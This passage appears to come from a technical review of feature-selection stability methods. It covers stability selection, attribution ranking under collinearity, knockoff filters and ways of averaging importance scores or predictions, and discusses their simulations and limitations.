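| Proxy X₁ | 50% | No |
| Proxy X₂ | 50% | No |
| Weaker lone feature X₃ | 80% | Yes |
| X₁ or X₂, counted together | 100% | Yes |

The analyst keeps the weaker signal and drops the stronger one. If X₂ had not been measured, X₁ would have been selected in nearly 100 percent of fits. With ten equally good proxies, each would be selected in about 10 percent of fits on average. If each fit selects only one proxy, the proxies' selection frequencies add up to at most 100 percent, so at most one of them can pass a threshold above 50 percent. The bounds on false selections require a threshold in that range.

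The theorem requires more than 40,000 rows and a hidden signal only slightly stronger than the lone feature. If β is much larger, both proxies may enter before X₃. But Faletto and Bien found the same problem in simulations with 200 rows and 100 features. Ten features were proxies with correlation 0.9 to a strong hidden signal, ten had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Stability selection tended to ignore the proxies, and for most model sizes it predicted worse than the plain lasso. It was also the most stable method they compared at most model sizes, because it left out the proxies so consistently.

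The 50 percent figures are averages over possible datasets. In any one dataset, one of the proxies will correlate slightly better with the outcome by chance. Let d be the difference between the two correlations divided by its standard error. If the proxies are equally good, d is a standard normal variable in large samples. A half-sample produces a new difference that varies around d with variance 1, so X₁ has the higher correlation with probability Φ(d). Across datasets, Φ(d) is uniformly distributed, so X₁'s selection frequency is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

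At a 70 percent threshold, there is therefore a 60 percent chance that one of the two proxies passes and a 40 percent chance that neither does. If X₁ passes with 85 percent of selections, X₂ has only 15 percent, which looks like strong evidence that X₁ is the better proxy even though the two are equally good.

### Counting selections by cluster

Faletto and Bien's remedy, cluster stability selection, first groups correlated features into clusters. A cluster counts as selected in a half-sample if the lasso selects at least one of its members. In the example above, the two proxies together score 100 percent and pass. Faletto and Bien prove that in their model, with a large enough sample, the expected selection frequency of the proxies' cluster is at least as high as that of X₃. Shah and Samworth's bound also applies to clusters.

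Clusters introduce another bias because larger clusters have more chances of being selected. If 20 independent null features each have a 2 percent chance of selection, the chance that at least one is selected is 33 percent. This chance increases less with cluster size when the features are correlated.

The result also depends on how the analyst draws the clusters. Faletto and Bien tested cluster stability selection on 1,058 lines of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, using 1,000 genetic variants to predict flowering time. They put two variants in the same cluster if their correlation was at least 0.5 or if a chain of such correlations linked them, so two variants in a cluster may have little correlation with each other. Over 100 random splits of the data, a version of cluster stability selection predicted flowering time best.

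That version represents each cluster by an average of its members, weighted in proportion to how often the lasso selected each one. For prediction, the ideal weight of a proxy is inversely proportional to its noise variance. In a simulation with five proxies that had a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden signal and ten that had a correlation of 0.5, weighting by selection frequency predicted better than weighting all members equally or keeping only the most selected one. The counts within a cluster can therefore help identify the less noisy proxies for the shared signal.

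Selection counts do not show which member of a correlated cluster affects the outcome. In Faletto and Bien's model, neither proxy does; only Z has an effect. Even when one member of the cluster is the cause, another can be selected more often. Suppose that gene A causes a disease and also drives gene B, which has no effect on the disease. If the laboratory measures A with a lot of error and B with very little, B may track A's true activity better than the measurement of A does, in which case the lasso will select B more often.

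Some methods reject a feature because a near-copy is often selected in its place. *StackFeat* (Yermekov and Herrera-Martí, 2026) adds up each feature's coefficients over repeated fits, counts how often the feature is selected, and keeps only features that rank near the top on both measures. The researchers list a feature "overshadowed by correlated alternatives" as one that the count requirement should remove. In data from 122 people, the method reduced 332 microRNAs, which are small molecules that regulate genes, to a panel of five for detecting COVID-19. Removing overshadowed features is reasonable if the goal is a short diagnostic panel, but a microRNA's absence from the panel is weak evidence about its role in the disease. When the researchers ran the method again 18 months later with additional random splits, they got the same five and took this as strong evidence that the markers were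 genuine, although both runs used the same 122 people.

### The attribution impossibility theorem

Attribution scores such as SHAP don't require a choice between two nearly identical features, but their rankings have a similar problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can have three properties at once. Let φ_j(f) be the importance of feature j in model f, for example its average absolute SHAP value.

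- A ranking is faithful to a model f if it places j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same ranking for every model.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes only that, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, some model scores j higher and another scores k higher. The paper calls this the Rashomon property.

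1. Suppose that a ranking has all three properties. Because it is complete, it places one of the two features above the other, say j above k.
2. Because it is stable, it places j above k for every model.
3. By the premise, some model gives k the higher score. Because the ranking is faithful to that model, it must place k above j, which contradicts step 1.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that saying a fixed ranking cannot agree with conflicting models is little more than restating the premise. The theorem is therefore only as useful as the premise is realistic. They justify the premise by symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, then swapping them inside any model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged. This argument does not depend on the correlation between the features, so it applies equally to two independent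 features with equal effects.

The order of correlated features is unstable only when the features are also similar in importance. In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, worst perimeter and worst area had a correlation of 0.98, and their order changed between models at a rate of 48 percent, close to the maximum of 50. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a rate of only 2 percent, because one feature was clearly more important. In a set of 32,581 loans, the applicant's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, and their order never became unstable. The subtitle's claim that no such ranking exists "Under Collinearity" is therefore broader than the paper's evidence.

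Caraker and colleagues checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The core theorem needs only the Rashomon property. Many of the other results need further assumptions from a list of 16 axioms. Showing that gradient boosting has the Rashomon property requires four of these axioms, and the formula for how unequal the scores become requires nine. Lean confirms that these results follow from the axioms, but it can't confirm that real boosting software satisfies them.

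### How unequal the scores become

Gradient boosting builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Suppose that two features have correlation ρ and that the first tree happens to split on feature j. In the paper's model, j absorbs the signal that the two share, leaving k with only a fraction 1 − ρ² of its variance to contribute. Over T trees, the axioms give j a total of T/(2 − ρ²) splits and k a total of (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). If a feature's importance is proportional to its number of splits, then

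φ_j / φ_k = 1/(1 − ρ²).

At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is about 5.3, so a feature could appear five times as important as its near-copy because of one chance event early in training. Caraker and colleagues measured much smaller ratios when they trained boosted trees of four depths on simulated data, with 30 seeds per setting, and compared the numbers of splits.

| | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
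|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1/(1 − ρ²) | 1.10 | 1.96 | 5.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.28 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| Depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.30 |
| Depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.90 |
| Depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.28 | 2.49 |

Caraker and colleagues' corrected formula for the ratio is 1/(1 − αρ²), where α is the share of a feature's signal that a tree captures. Splitting a normally distributed feature once, at its median, captures 2/π of its variance, or about 64 percent. For trees with one split, the best-fitting α was 0.60, which gives a ratio of 1.95 at ρ = 0.9, close to the measured 1.99. The formula fails for trees of depth 10, where the ratio is already above 2 when the correlation is weak. It also assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits, which is only roughly true. The SHAP value per split varied between models by about 35 percent with one-split trees and 66 percent with trees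 of depth 6. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

They expect random forests to behave better because each tree grows independently of the others. The ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows, although they didn't test this. They treat the ratio as infinite for the lasso, which gives one feature in a correlated group a nonzero coefficient and sets the others to zero.

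### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues measured how common unstable rankings are by training 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 in either direction, and counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10 percent of its models (at least three of the 20) ranked any such pair differently from the majority. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 percent) were unstable, including 12 of the 34 with fewer than 20 features and 40 of the other 43.

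The survey counted a dataset toward the 68 percent if any correlated pair changed, even one near the bottom of the ranking, but the paper's introduction presents the figure as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes. Datasets with more features have more pairs that could change, which may explain much of the difference between small and large datasets. Most of the datasets came from a benchmark collection that may not be typical of real applications. When the researchers tried three configurations of the boosting software on eight datasets, four to six of the datasets were unstable, depending on the configuration.

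The paper calls 68 percent a conservative lower bound, because a sample of 20 models will often miss an unstable pair. A pair whose true rate is 10 percent reaches the cut-off only 32 percent of the time. Elsewhere the paper puts the survey's power at about 60 percent, which matches a true rate of 15 percent. But errors also occur in the other direction, since a pair with a true rate of 5 percent still reaches the cut-off 7.5 percent of the time. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they behaved independently, at least one would reach it 79 percent of the time. So the survey shows that changes in order are common, but it doesn't establish a minimum.

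As with selection counts, the stability of the rankings depends on what the analyst varies. With row and column sampling switched off, the boosting software used no random numbers, so all 50 models of the tumour data ranked the features identically whatever the seed. Training each model on a different 80 percent of the rows instead made the order of 45 of the 435 feature pairs unstable.

In a simulated lending system with five correlated income features, 43 percent of 6,602 rejected applicants got different main reasons for their rejection depending on which of 25 models was used.

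### Averaging SHAP values and reporting ties

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, gives up completeness by allowing ties between features. It trains about 25 models with different seeds and averages each feature's absolute SHAP value across them. Unlike methods that average the models' predictions, it changes only the explanation. For each pair of features, the analyst divides the average difference in importance by its standard error and reports a tie if the result is below 1.96.

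In simulations with correlation 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated pairs changed order from 18.7 to 3.7 percent. Averaging worked less well on the two tumour measurements with correlation 0.98, where the rate fell from 45 percent with one model to 30 percent with 25. The rate was zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so there was no second set to compare. By their formula, reducing the rate to 5 percent for this pair would take about 120 models.

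Whether two features tie also depends on how many models the analyst trains. The average difference in importance between perimeter and area is about 0.15 times its standard deviation across models. With 25 models, the test statistic is about 0.15 × √25 = 0.75, so the method treats them as tied. With 1,000 models, it would be about 4.7, and the method would rank perimeter above area. That ranking would be reproducible on this dataset, but it could still result from chance variation in these patients' data.

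When features are nearly interchangeable, a tie is still a more accurate summary of the models than a ranking that depends on the seed. But a tie doesn't show whether either feature causes the outcome. Perimeter and area both describe the size of the same cell nuclei, and doctors measure them to diagnose a tumour that neither one causes. The tie would look the same if one feature were a cause and the other only a correlate.

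A common suggestion is to use conditional SHAP, which accounts for the correlations when it fills in the values of missing features. Caraker and colleagues prove that this doesn't help when two features have equal causal effects and symmetric positions in the causal structure, because the swapping argument still applies. They also simulated an outcome equal to β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + 0.5X₃ plus noise. When X₁ and X₂ had equal effects, their order changed about half the time under both ordinary SHAP and a variant called interventional SHAP. When the effects were 1.5 and 0.5, the order never changed under either method.

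The results between these extremes conflict. At a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, one of the paper's experiments gives a rate of 48 percent and another gives zero, so it is unclear how large a difference in effects is enough. The software's interventional mode also only approximates causal SHAP, as the paper notes. Both correlated features had a real effect in every simulation, so the experiments don't show whether the method can distinguish a cause from a feature that is only correlated with it.

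Experiments can separate two such features only by breaking the correlation between them. According to the paper's calculations, if changing one feature still moves the other with a correlation of 0.9, the minimum number of experimental samples is 100 times larger than if the other feature stays fixed.

Averaging SHAP values over models also preserves how SHAP divides credit within each model. *MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) gives an example in which X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes X₃, and X₃ causes Y, with independent noise of variance 1 added at each step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add nothing to the prediction of Y. But their Shapley values, measured by how much each feature reduces the prediction error, are 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃. The Shapley average gives X₁ credit because it helps predict Y when neither X₂ nor X₃ is present.

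Zheng and Raskutti replace the average with the minimum. In this example, the minimum is 0 for X₁ and X₂ and 1 for X₃, so the method keeps only X₃. This is the right answer for an analyst who wants the smallest set of predictors. But raising X₁ by one unit would raise Y by one unit, just as raising X₃ would, so a method that removes redundant features can remove real causes. Their proof for statistical prediction assumes that the outcome doesn't influence any of the features, so it doesn't cover cases such as a blood marker that changes because of the disease.

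### Features with more places to split

Counts from tree ensembles are also biased toward features with more possible splits, even when the features are uncorrelated. At each branching point, or node, the algorithm tests every possible split on the available features and keeps the best one. A yes-or-no feature has one possible split, a feature with ten ordered values has nine, and one with ten unordered categories has 511. Each additional split gives a feature another chance to match the outcome by accident.

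Even a small difference in the number of categories affects which feature a tree selects. Suppose a tree must choose between two null features, one with two categories and one with three categories of equal size. The three-category feature offers three splits, and in a large sample the best of them beats the other feature's only split about 69 percent of the time. Strobl and colleagues reported this kind of bias, along with the effect of bootstrap sampling, in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007). Konukoglu and Ganz summarise the finding in *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest* (2014), writing that all three basic importance measures for random forests favour continuous features and those with many categories.

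Konukoglu and Ganz derive a threshold for selection counts in a random forest, where a feature's count is the number of nodes that split on it. They assume that if no feature is related to the outcome, each of the F features is equally likely to be chosen at any node. In a forest of T trees with K splitting nodes each, a feature's count then follows a binomial distribution with TK trials and success probability 1/F. The analyst picks the lowest threshold that a count from this distribution would exceed with a probability of at most, say, 1 percent. This requires no extra computation, whereas the usual alternative is to shuffle the outcome and regrow the forest many times.

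For example, with 1,000 features and 10,000 nodes, a null feature would be selected 10 times on average. The 1 percent threshold is 18 selections, and about seven of 1,000 null features would exceed it. In simulations with 200 cases, 20 features and no real relationships, Konukoglu and Ganz found that their formula accurately predicted the average false positive rate. They also report that false positive rates were roughly as intended for simulated brain measurements with realistic correlations.

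All the null features in the 20-feature simulations had the same continuous distribution, so they had equally many places to split. When features differ in the number of possible splits, the assumption that null features are equally likely to be chosen fails. In the example with 10,000 nodes, a null feature that is twice as likely as average to be chosen has an expected count of 20 and exceeds the threshold 62 percent of the time. Adding trees makes these false positives more common. A null feature with a 30 percent advantage exceeds the threshold about 7 percent of the time with 10,000 nodes but about 68 percent with 100,000, because the advantage is easier to distinguish from chance in a larger forest. Konukoglu and Ganz note that their threshold also works with unbiased trees, which use statistical tests to choose the feature before looking for the best split.

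Vote-splitting also affects these counts. If a single relevant feature would get 30 splits in the forest of 10,000 nodes, dividing them among three equally good copies would leave each with about ten, the same as a typical null feature.

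## Simulations in which the true features are known

In a simulation, researchers choose which features affect the outcome, so they can check whether a method selects the right ones. The false discovery proportion is the share of selected features that don't affect the outcome, and power is the share of true features that the method selects.

Repeating an analysis on real data can't provide this check. In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) run an explanation method many times on one prediction and calculate how strongly the runs support a hypothesis about which features are relevant, on a scale from minus infinity to plus infinity. When the hypothesis comes from the method's own average output, the support tends to plus infinity as the runs become more alike. But a method that names the same wrong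 features in every run scores minus infinity if the hypothesis comes from known truth.

### Artificial features as controls

Two methods in these tests compare real features with artificial ones. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a measured feature, built without using the outcome, that has the same correlations with the other features as the original. If the original is null, it and its knockoff are equally likely to have the larger coefficient in a lasso that includes both. The number of knockoffs whose coefficients are larger than their originals' by some margin therefore estimates how many null features have coefficients larger than their knockoffs' by that margin.

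To apply this, the analyst calculates W_j, the absolute coefficient of feature j minus that of its knockoff. The filter keeps every feature with W_j ≥ t, where t is the smallest cut-off that satisfies

(1 + #{W_j ≤ −t}) / #{W_j ≥ t} ≤ q.

If the analyst knows the joint distribution of the features, the expected false discovery proportion is at most q. In practice the analyst has to estimate that distribution, so the guarantee is only approximate.

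Hédou and colleagues introduced Stabl in *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl* (2024). Stabl adds artificial features, either knockoffs or shuffled features, to the data and runs stability selection on all the features together. It uses how often the artificial features are selected to set the threshold for the real ones. On real datasets with 1,400 to 35,000 features, it selected between 4 and 34 candidate biomarkers.

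### Voting over 25 splits

*Select-then-Knock*, described earlier, applies the knockoff filter in each of 25 random splits and takes a majority vote over the results. Its main configuration screens on half of the rows and passes at least 10 candidates to the filter. A larger configuration screens on 70 percent of the rows and passes at least 20 candidates.

The main simulations have 800 cases and 5,000 normally distributed features in blocks of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 within each block. The outcome is a linear function of 1 to 20 true features, each in a different block, plus noise. To isolate the effect of voting, Nir and Keinan compared each final list with the average of the 25 lists that produced it.

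| True features | Main: change in false discovery proportion | Main: change in power | Larger: change in false discovery proportion | Larger: change in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.257 | +0.004 | −0.267 | +0.018 |
| 3 | −0.230 | +0.004 | −0.275 | +0.008 |
| 5 | −0.232 | +0.043 | −0.254 | +0.022 |
| 10 | −0.209 | +0.023 | −0.194 | +0.040 |
| 15 | −0.230 | −0.037 | −0.201 | +0.021 |
| 20 | −0.255 | −0.037 | −0.213 | +0.014 |

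Each row is an average over ten datasets. Voting lowered the false discovery proportion by 0.19 to 0.28 in every case, a large improvement. Power changed little, except that the main configuration lost some when there were many true features. With 20 true features, a single split found 18.7 percent of them on average, and the final list contained 15 percent, because the majority rule usually drops a feature that fewer than half of the splits would select.

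The loss was greater for PC-Knockoff, an existing method that also screens on some rows and tests on others. With 20 true features, on average, a single split found 10.5 percent of them, and 57 percent of the features it selected were false. After voting, the false discovery proportion was zero, but the list contained only 3 percent of the true features, or 0.6 features per dataset. Nir and Keinan count the false discovery proportion of an empty list as zero, so a method can score perfectly on this measure by selecting almost nothing.

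The comparison with Stabl also depends on the number of true features. With three true features, the main configuration selected all three and no others in all ten datasets. Stabl also selected all three every time, but its mean false discovery proportion was 0.29. With 20 true features, Stabl's power was 0.37, compared with 0.15 for the main configuration and 0.33 for the larger one. Stabl's false discovery proportion was 0.14, and the larger configuration's was 0.04.

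When there is one true feature, a split can keep it only if it also keeps a false one. The filter uses q = 0.5, and if just one feature passes the cut-off, the ratio in the formula is at least (1 + 0)/1 = 1, which is above q. Each split therefore keeps either no features or at least two. The main configuration found the true feature in two of ten datasets, while Stabl found it in all ten, with a mean false discovery proportion of 0.81.

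Nir and Keinan also used real activity measurements of 19,201 genes in 800 cell lines, and generated artificial outcomes from a few of those genes. This keeps the correlations found in real data while it is still known which features truly matter.

| | Power, 3 true genes | False discovery proportion, 3 true genes | Power, 10 true genes | False discovery proportion, 10 true genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
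| Main configuration | 0.967 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.017 |
| Stabl | 0.967 | 0.377 | 0.53 | 0.147 |

The lasso tuned by cross-validation found all three true genes, but it selected 24.7 genes on average, and 86 percent of them were false. The larger configuration's advantage on artificial features did not carry over to real correlations, where its power was 0.833 with three true genes and 0.49 with ten.

### Data with no true features

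Nir and Keinan generated 180 datasets in which no feature is related to the outcome, so the correct list of relevant features is empty. The datasets differed in the number of features and in how correlated the features were.

| Method | Datasets in which it selected something |
|---|---|
| *Select-then-Knock*, either configuration | 0 of 180 |
| Lasso tuned by cross-validation | 113 of 180 |
| Version that screens and tests on the same rows, without voting | 125 of 180 |
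| Stabl | 158 of 180 |

A list of features selected by Stabl is therefore not in itself evidence that the data contain any signal. This matters in biomarker research, where analysts often don't know whether the measured molecules are related to the disease at all.

Voting explains only part of the procedure's success. In a separate set of 30 datasets without signal, an average of 6.7 percent of single splits selected anything, and after voting nothing was selected in any dataset. Most of the protection therefore came from the individual splits, where the filter tests candidates on rows that weren't used to choose them. The version that reuses the same rows does far worse, but it also differs in other settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing rows. With only 30 datasets, the true rate after voting could still be as high as 11 percent.

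### An older comparison across 2,394 scenarios

Earlier work also found few false selections and many missed features. *High-dimensional regression in practice* (Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) compared stability selection with six other regression methods, including the lasso, on data simulated from linear models. The 2,394 scenarios, each with 64 simulated datasets, ranged from 100 to 300 cases, 500 to 4,000 features and 10 to 40 true features.

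In most scenarios where the methods missed some true features, stability selection had the smallest share of false selections and the lowest power. When the features were independent, at least 45 percent of the lasso's selections were false on average in every scenario, while the figure for stability selection fell below 20 percent in the most favourable scenarios. But at the lowest signal strength, where the true features together explained a fifth of the variation in the outcome, stability selection was no more precise than the other methods.

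Wang and colleagues also tested whether selection frequency ranks features well. When the features were independent, ranking them by frequency worked no better, and sometimes worse, than ranking them by the largest penalty at which a single lasso path still included each one. This fits the calculation for single tests, in which the frequency gives no information beyond the strength of the original association. When the features were correlated, frequency sometimes ranked them better than the lasso did, but ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero, usually did better still.

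These results depend on the settings. The main simulations used the software's defaults, which draw 63 percent of the rows, keep features with a frequency of at least 0.6 and set no limit on the expected number of false selections. A separate test with 200 cases and 1,000 features, 20 of them true, used much stricter settings. The strictest missed most of the true features and had poor average precision, so a stricter threshold does not always produce a more accurate list.

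### Averaging scores or averaging predictions

A selection count doesn't measure how much a feature contributes once it is in the model. To measure this, analysts usually calculate an importance score in each model and average the scores. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue that it is often better to average the models' predictions first and calculate importance once, for the combined model.

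Their main measure, leave-one-covariate-out or LOCO, is the increase in a model's expected error when the analyst refits it without feature j. The true importance is the same increase for the best possible predictors, with and without j. A trained model's excess risk is the amount by which its expected error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Subtracting the true importance from the estimate gives

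estimation error = (excess risk without j) − (excess risk with j) + sampling error,

where the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of cases n grows. Earlier theory assumed that the excess risks shrink faster than this and can be ignored. Paillard and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for neural networks and random forests with many inputs, so the excess risks can dominate the error.

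Averaging the scores of many models reduces random variation, but it leaves the average excess risk in place. Averaging the predictions reduces the excess risk itself. For any convex loss, the error of an average prediction is at most the average of the errors. With squared error, the reduction is exact. Let f* be the best predictor, f_b the prediction of model b, and f̄ the average of the B predictions. Then

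(1/B) · Σ_b (f_b − f*)² = (f̄ − f*)² + (1/B) · Σ_b (f_b − f̄)².

Averaged over cases, the left side is the mean excess risk of the individual models, and the first term on the right is the excess risk of the combined model. Averaging the predictions therefore lowers the excess risk below that mean by an amount equal to the disagreement between the models.

Suppose one model overestimates every case by e and another underestimates every case by e. Each has an excess risk of e², so their average excess risk is also e². But the errors cancel when their predictions are averaged, so the combined model has no excess risk.

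A lower excess risk doesn't always mean a more accurate importance score, because the score depends on the difference between two excess risks. The table shows the error in the LOCO score for three pairs of models.

| Errors of the two models with feature j | Errors of the two models without it | Error after averaging scores | Error after averaging predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −2 | +1 and −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 0 |
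| +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | +1 and +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

In the first row, averaging the scores makes the feature look less important than it is, and averaging the predictions corrects this. In the third row, averaging the predictions makes the score worse, because the mistakes of the models with the feature cancel, while both models without it make the same mistake, which averaging can't remove.

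Paillard and colleagues give a formula that excludes this third case. By this formula, averaging the predictions of B models whose outputs have correlation ρ multiplies the estimation error by ρ + (1 − ρ)/B. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, the error would fall to 55 percent of its original size. The proof assumes that the models' systematic errors cancel, which happens only if they are equally large with and without the feature. The formula therefore describes errors from random variation in training, and the general case for averaging predictions rests more on the experiments.

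### How the advantage depends on the importance measure

The argument also applies to SAGE, a measure similar to SHAP that divides up the reduction in a model's error instead of its prediction. It applies much less to measures that evaluate the same fitted model twice, such as conditional feature importance, which replaces a feature's values with random draws from its distribution given the other features and records how much the error grows. The new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones, so the model's squared deviation from the best predictor has the same average before and after the replacement, and it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. In the example with errors of +e and −e, both ways of averaging give the right score.

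Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values, behaves similarly in the tests. Combining the models improved the predictions substantially but barely improved the importance scores. The theory for this measure needs an extra assumption, because shuffling correlated features can create combinations of values that never occur in the data.

The two approaches give exactly the same result for integrated gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path between a baseline input and the actual input. The calculation is linear, so the score of an average prediction equals the average of the scores. Signed SHAP values for single predictions also have this property, but the absolute values that analysts often average do not. If a feature raises a prediction by 1 in one model and lowers it by 1 in another, DASH, which averages absolute SHAP values, would give it an importance of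 1, even though it has no effect on the combined prediction.

### Benchmarks and the UK Biobank

Paillard and colleagues compared averaging predictions with averaging scores on three standard nonlinear functions with 20 features, many of them irrelevant or nearly so. They treated importance values calculated from 100,000 cases as the truth. Across 100 random seeds, averaging predictions gave more accurate LOCO and SAGE scores and generally separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging scores sometimes had lower variance, but its bias made the total error higher. The two approaches differed more when the models came from different resamples than when only the random choices in training changed.

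The same advantage appeared with 100 features, of which 25 were relevant. In a test with a large pretrained model for tabular data, the scores were again more accurate, but both approaches separated relevant from irrelevant features almost perfectly. More accurate scores therefore don't always change which features are selected.

A test on breast cancer data used 572 patients and 50 genes. Earlier studies had linked ten of the genes to the cancer's subtypes, and the researchers shuffled the values of the other 40 across patients. Ranking the genes by their importance to the combined model recovered the ten known genes sooner than ranking them by average scores. Shuffling broke any link between the 40 genes and the subtypes, but it also removed their correlations with the ten known genes, which made the task easier than an ordinary genetic study.

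The largest application used data from 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a British health study, to predict body mass index from 2,922 blood proteins. The researchers kept the 50 proteins with the strongest individual associations and trained ten boosted-tree models. The combined model explained 62 percent of the variance, compared with 54 percent for an average single model. Leptin, a hormone that fat cells produce, and FABP4, a protein associated with body fat, had high importance under both approaches. IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2 were clearly important only in the combined model, because the error bars on their average scores across the single models largely overlapped zero.

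Earlier research links both proteins to insulin and body fat, which makes the result plausible, but nobody knows their true importance in these data. The ten models also had very different settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1, and some may have predicted much worse than others. An analyst who averages scores would normally exclude poor models first, so this comparison may exaggerate the advantage of averaging predictions.

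### Averaging scores over good models only

Averaging scores can still be better than relying on one model. In *Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models*, Gyawali, Liu and colleagues (2022) simulated data with 500 features, 25 of which had a linear effect on the outcome. They trained networks with 300 combinations of settings and saved a score for each feature after each of 300 passes through the data, giving 90,000 sets of scores per dataset. They applied a knockoff filter with a target false discovery rate of 20 percent.

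At one signal strength, the network with the lowest validation error gave a power of 0.527. Averaging the scores of the 500 networks with the lowest validation errors raised this to 0.559, and another way of choosing 500 networks raised it to 0.600. The false discovery rate stayed under control. In a protein dataset, the best single network yielded 46 selected features and the average over the 100 best yielded 60, but an average that included poor networks yielded only 8. Gyawali and colleagues did not test averaging the networks' predictions instead.

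The Rashomon importance distribution, which Donnelly and colleagues proposed, makes the restriction to good models systematic. The analyst finds the Rashomon set of good models for each of many bootstrap resamples and calculates the importance of feature j in every model. For any value k, the distribution gives

RID_j(k) = the average, over resamples, of the share of good models in which feature j has importance at most k.

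Each resample has equal weight, however many good models it has. The result is a full distribution instead of a single average, so an analyst can see whether a feature is moderately important in all good models or highly important in a few.

One theorem shows that with B ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²) resamples, the estimate of RID_j(k) is within t of the value that infinitely many resamples of the same dataset would give, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, 738 resamples put it within 0.05 with at least 95 percent probability. The theorem doesn't cover how unusual the dataset itself might be.

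A second theorem connects the distribution to the process that generated the data. It assumes that if the good models resemble the true process in their losses, they also resemble it in their feature importances. Donnelly and colleagues show that this assumption is realistic for several model classes, including linear models, but it can fail when features are redundant. Suppose that the outcome is X₁ plus noise, X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the model class contains only two models, one whose prediction is X₁ and one whose prediction is X₂. Both have the same loss as the true process, but X₁ has no importance in the second model, so the distribution assigns a probability of one half to X₁ having zero importance.

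The simulations used four known processes with 28 features in total, of which 15 were relevant. The task was to identify the irrelevant features in each process, given how many there were. The Rashomon method got every feature right, and so did four of the simpler methods. Most of the competing methods also used 500 bootstrap resamples, so this test shows little advantage from collecting all the good models.

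In a harder test, the researchers checked whether an interval computed from one dataset contained the importance that the true process had in 500 new datasets. The Rashomon intervals did so about 95 percent of the time, while each competing method failed almost completely for at least one feature. The researchers also compared intervals from 50 independently generated datasets. The median similarity was 0.69, where 1 means identical intervals, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that consider all good models but don't resample. This is stronger evidence of stability than agreement between bootstrap resamples, because the 50 datasets share no rows.

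These tests don't show whether it is better to average scores or predictions. Paillard and colleagues cite the Rashomon distribution as an example of averaging scores, but their experiments averaged scores over resampled or reseeded models, not over Rashomon sets. The two methods also have different aims. An analyst who wants to know how much good models differ in their use of a feature needs the individual scores, which a combined model doesn't provide. The Rashomon approach also works only for model classes in which software can find all the good models, such as sparse decision trees and linear models.

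### RoSHAP

RoSHAP, from Xiang and colleagues, includes the stability of a feature's scores in its ranking. The analyst refits a model on many bootstrap resamples and adds up the absolute SHAP values for each feature in each fit. If P₀ is the share of fits in which this total is zero, m is the median of the non-zero totals and s is the standard deviation of all the totals, then

RoSHAP = (1 − P₀) · m²/s.

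A feature scores highly if most fits use it, its contribution is large and the contribution varies little.

The simulation had 600 cases and 1,000 features, of which ten carried signals of decreasing strength. With 1,000 resamples, RoSHAP placed eight of the ten in the top 12, and the other two came 53rd and 85th. With ten resamples, it also placed eight in the top 12, but the last true feature fell to 317th. A single SHAP run ranked four true features at the top but gave no importance to four other true features, including the one with the strongest signal.

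Repeating the fit helped here because a single unlucky run could miss the strongest feature. Frequency of use was less informative for weak signals. The feature ranked 85th had a non-zero contribution in 63 percent of fits, but 75 null features ranked above it.

The test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the RoSHAP formula, because Xiang and colleagues did not compare it with a plain average of SHAP values over the same resamples. A single run of LIME, which explains each prediction by fitting a simple model around it, placed seven of the ten true features in its top 15. RoSHAP's advantage over a single SHAP run is therefore larger than its advantage over single-run methods in general.

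On real data, the selection methods could be judged only by how well a model predicts from the selected features. Models using RoSHAP's features predicted well on leukaemia data with 72 samples. On a dataset of molecules, all the methods performed about equally, probably because many features carried similar information. When different sets of features predict equally well, predictive performance can't show which set is right.

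### How planted signals differ from real data

The tests of selection counts all used linear outcomes, which suit the lasso and related methods. In the earlier example where the outcome depends on whether two coin flips differ, a lasso without an interaction term would rarely select either flip, however many times the analyst repeated the fit. The Rashomon simulations and those of Paillard and colleagues include nonlinear outcomes, but they have at most 100 features, not thousands.

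Nir and Keinan also used true features that were not strongly correlated with each other. In the artificial data each one was in a different block, and in the cell line data no two had a correlation above 0.5. The simulations therefore included no near-copies that both affect the outcome. Different models can select different near-copies, so that each recurs less often. Genes that work together in the same process are often strongly correlated, so a method might miss more true features in a real study than it did here.

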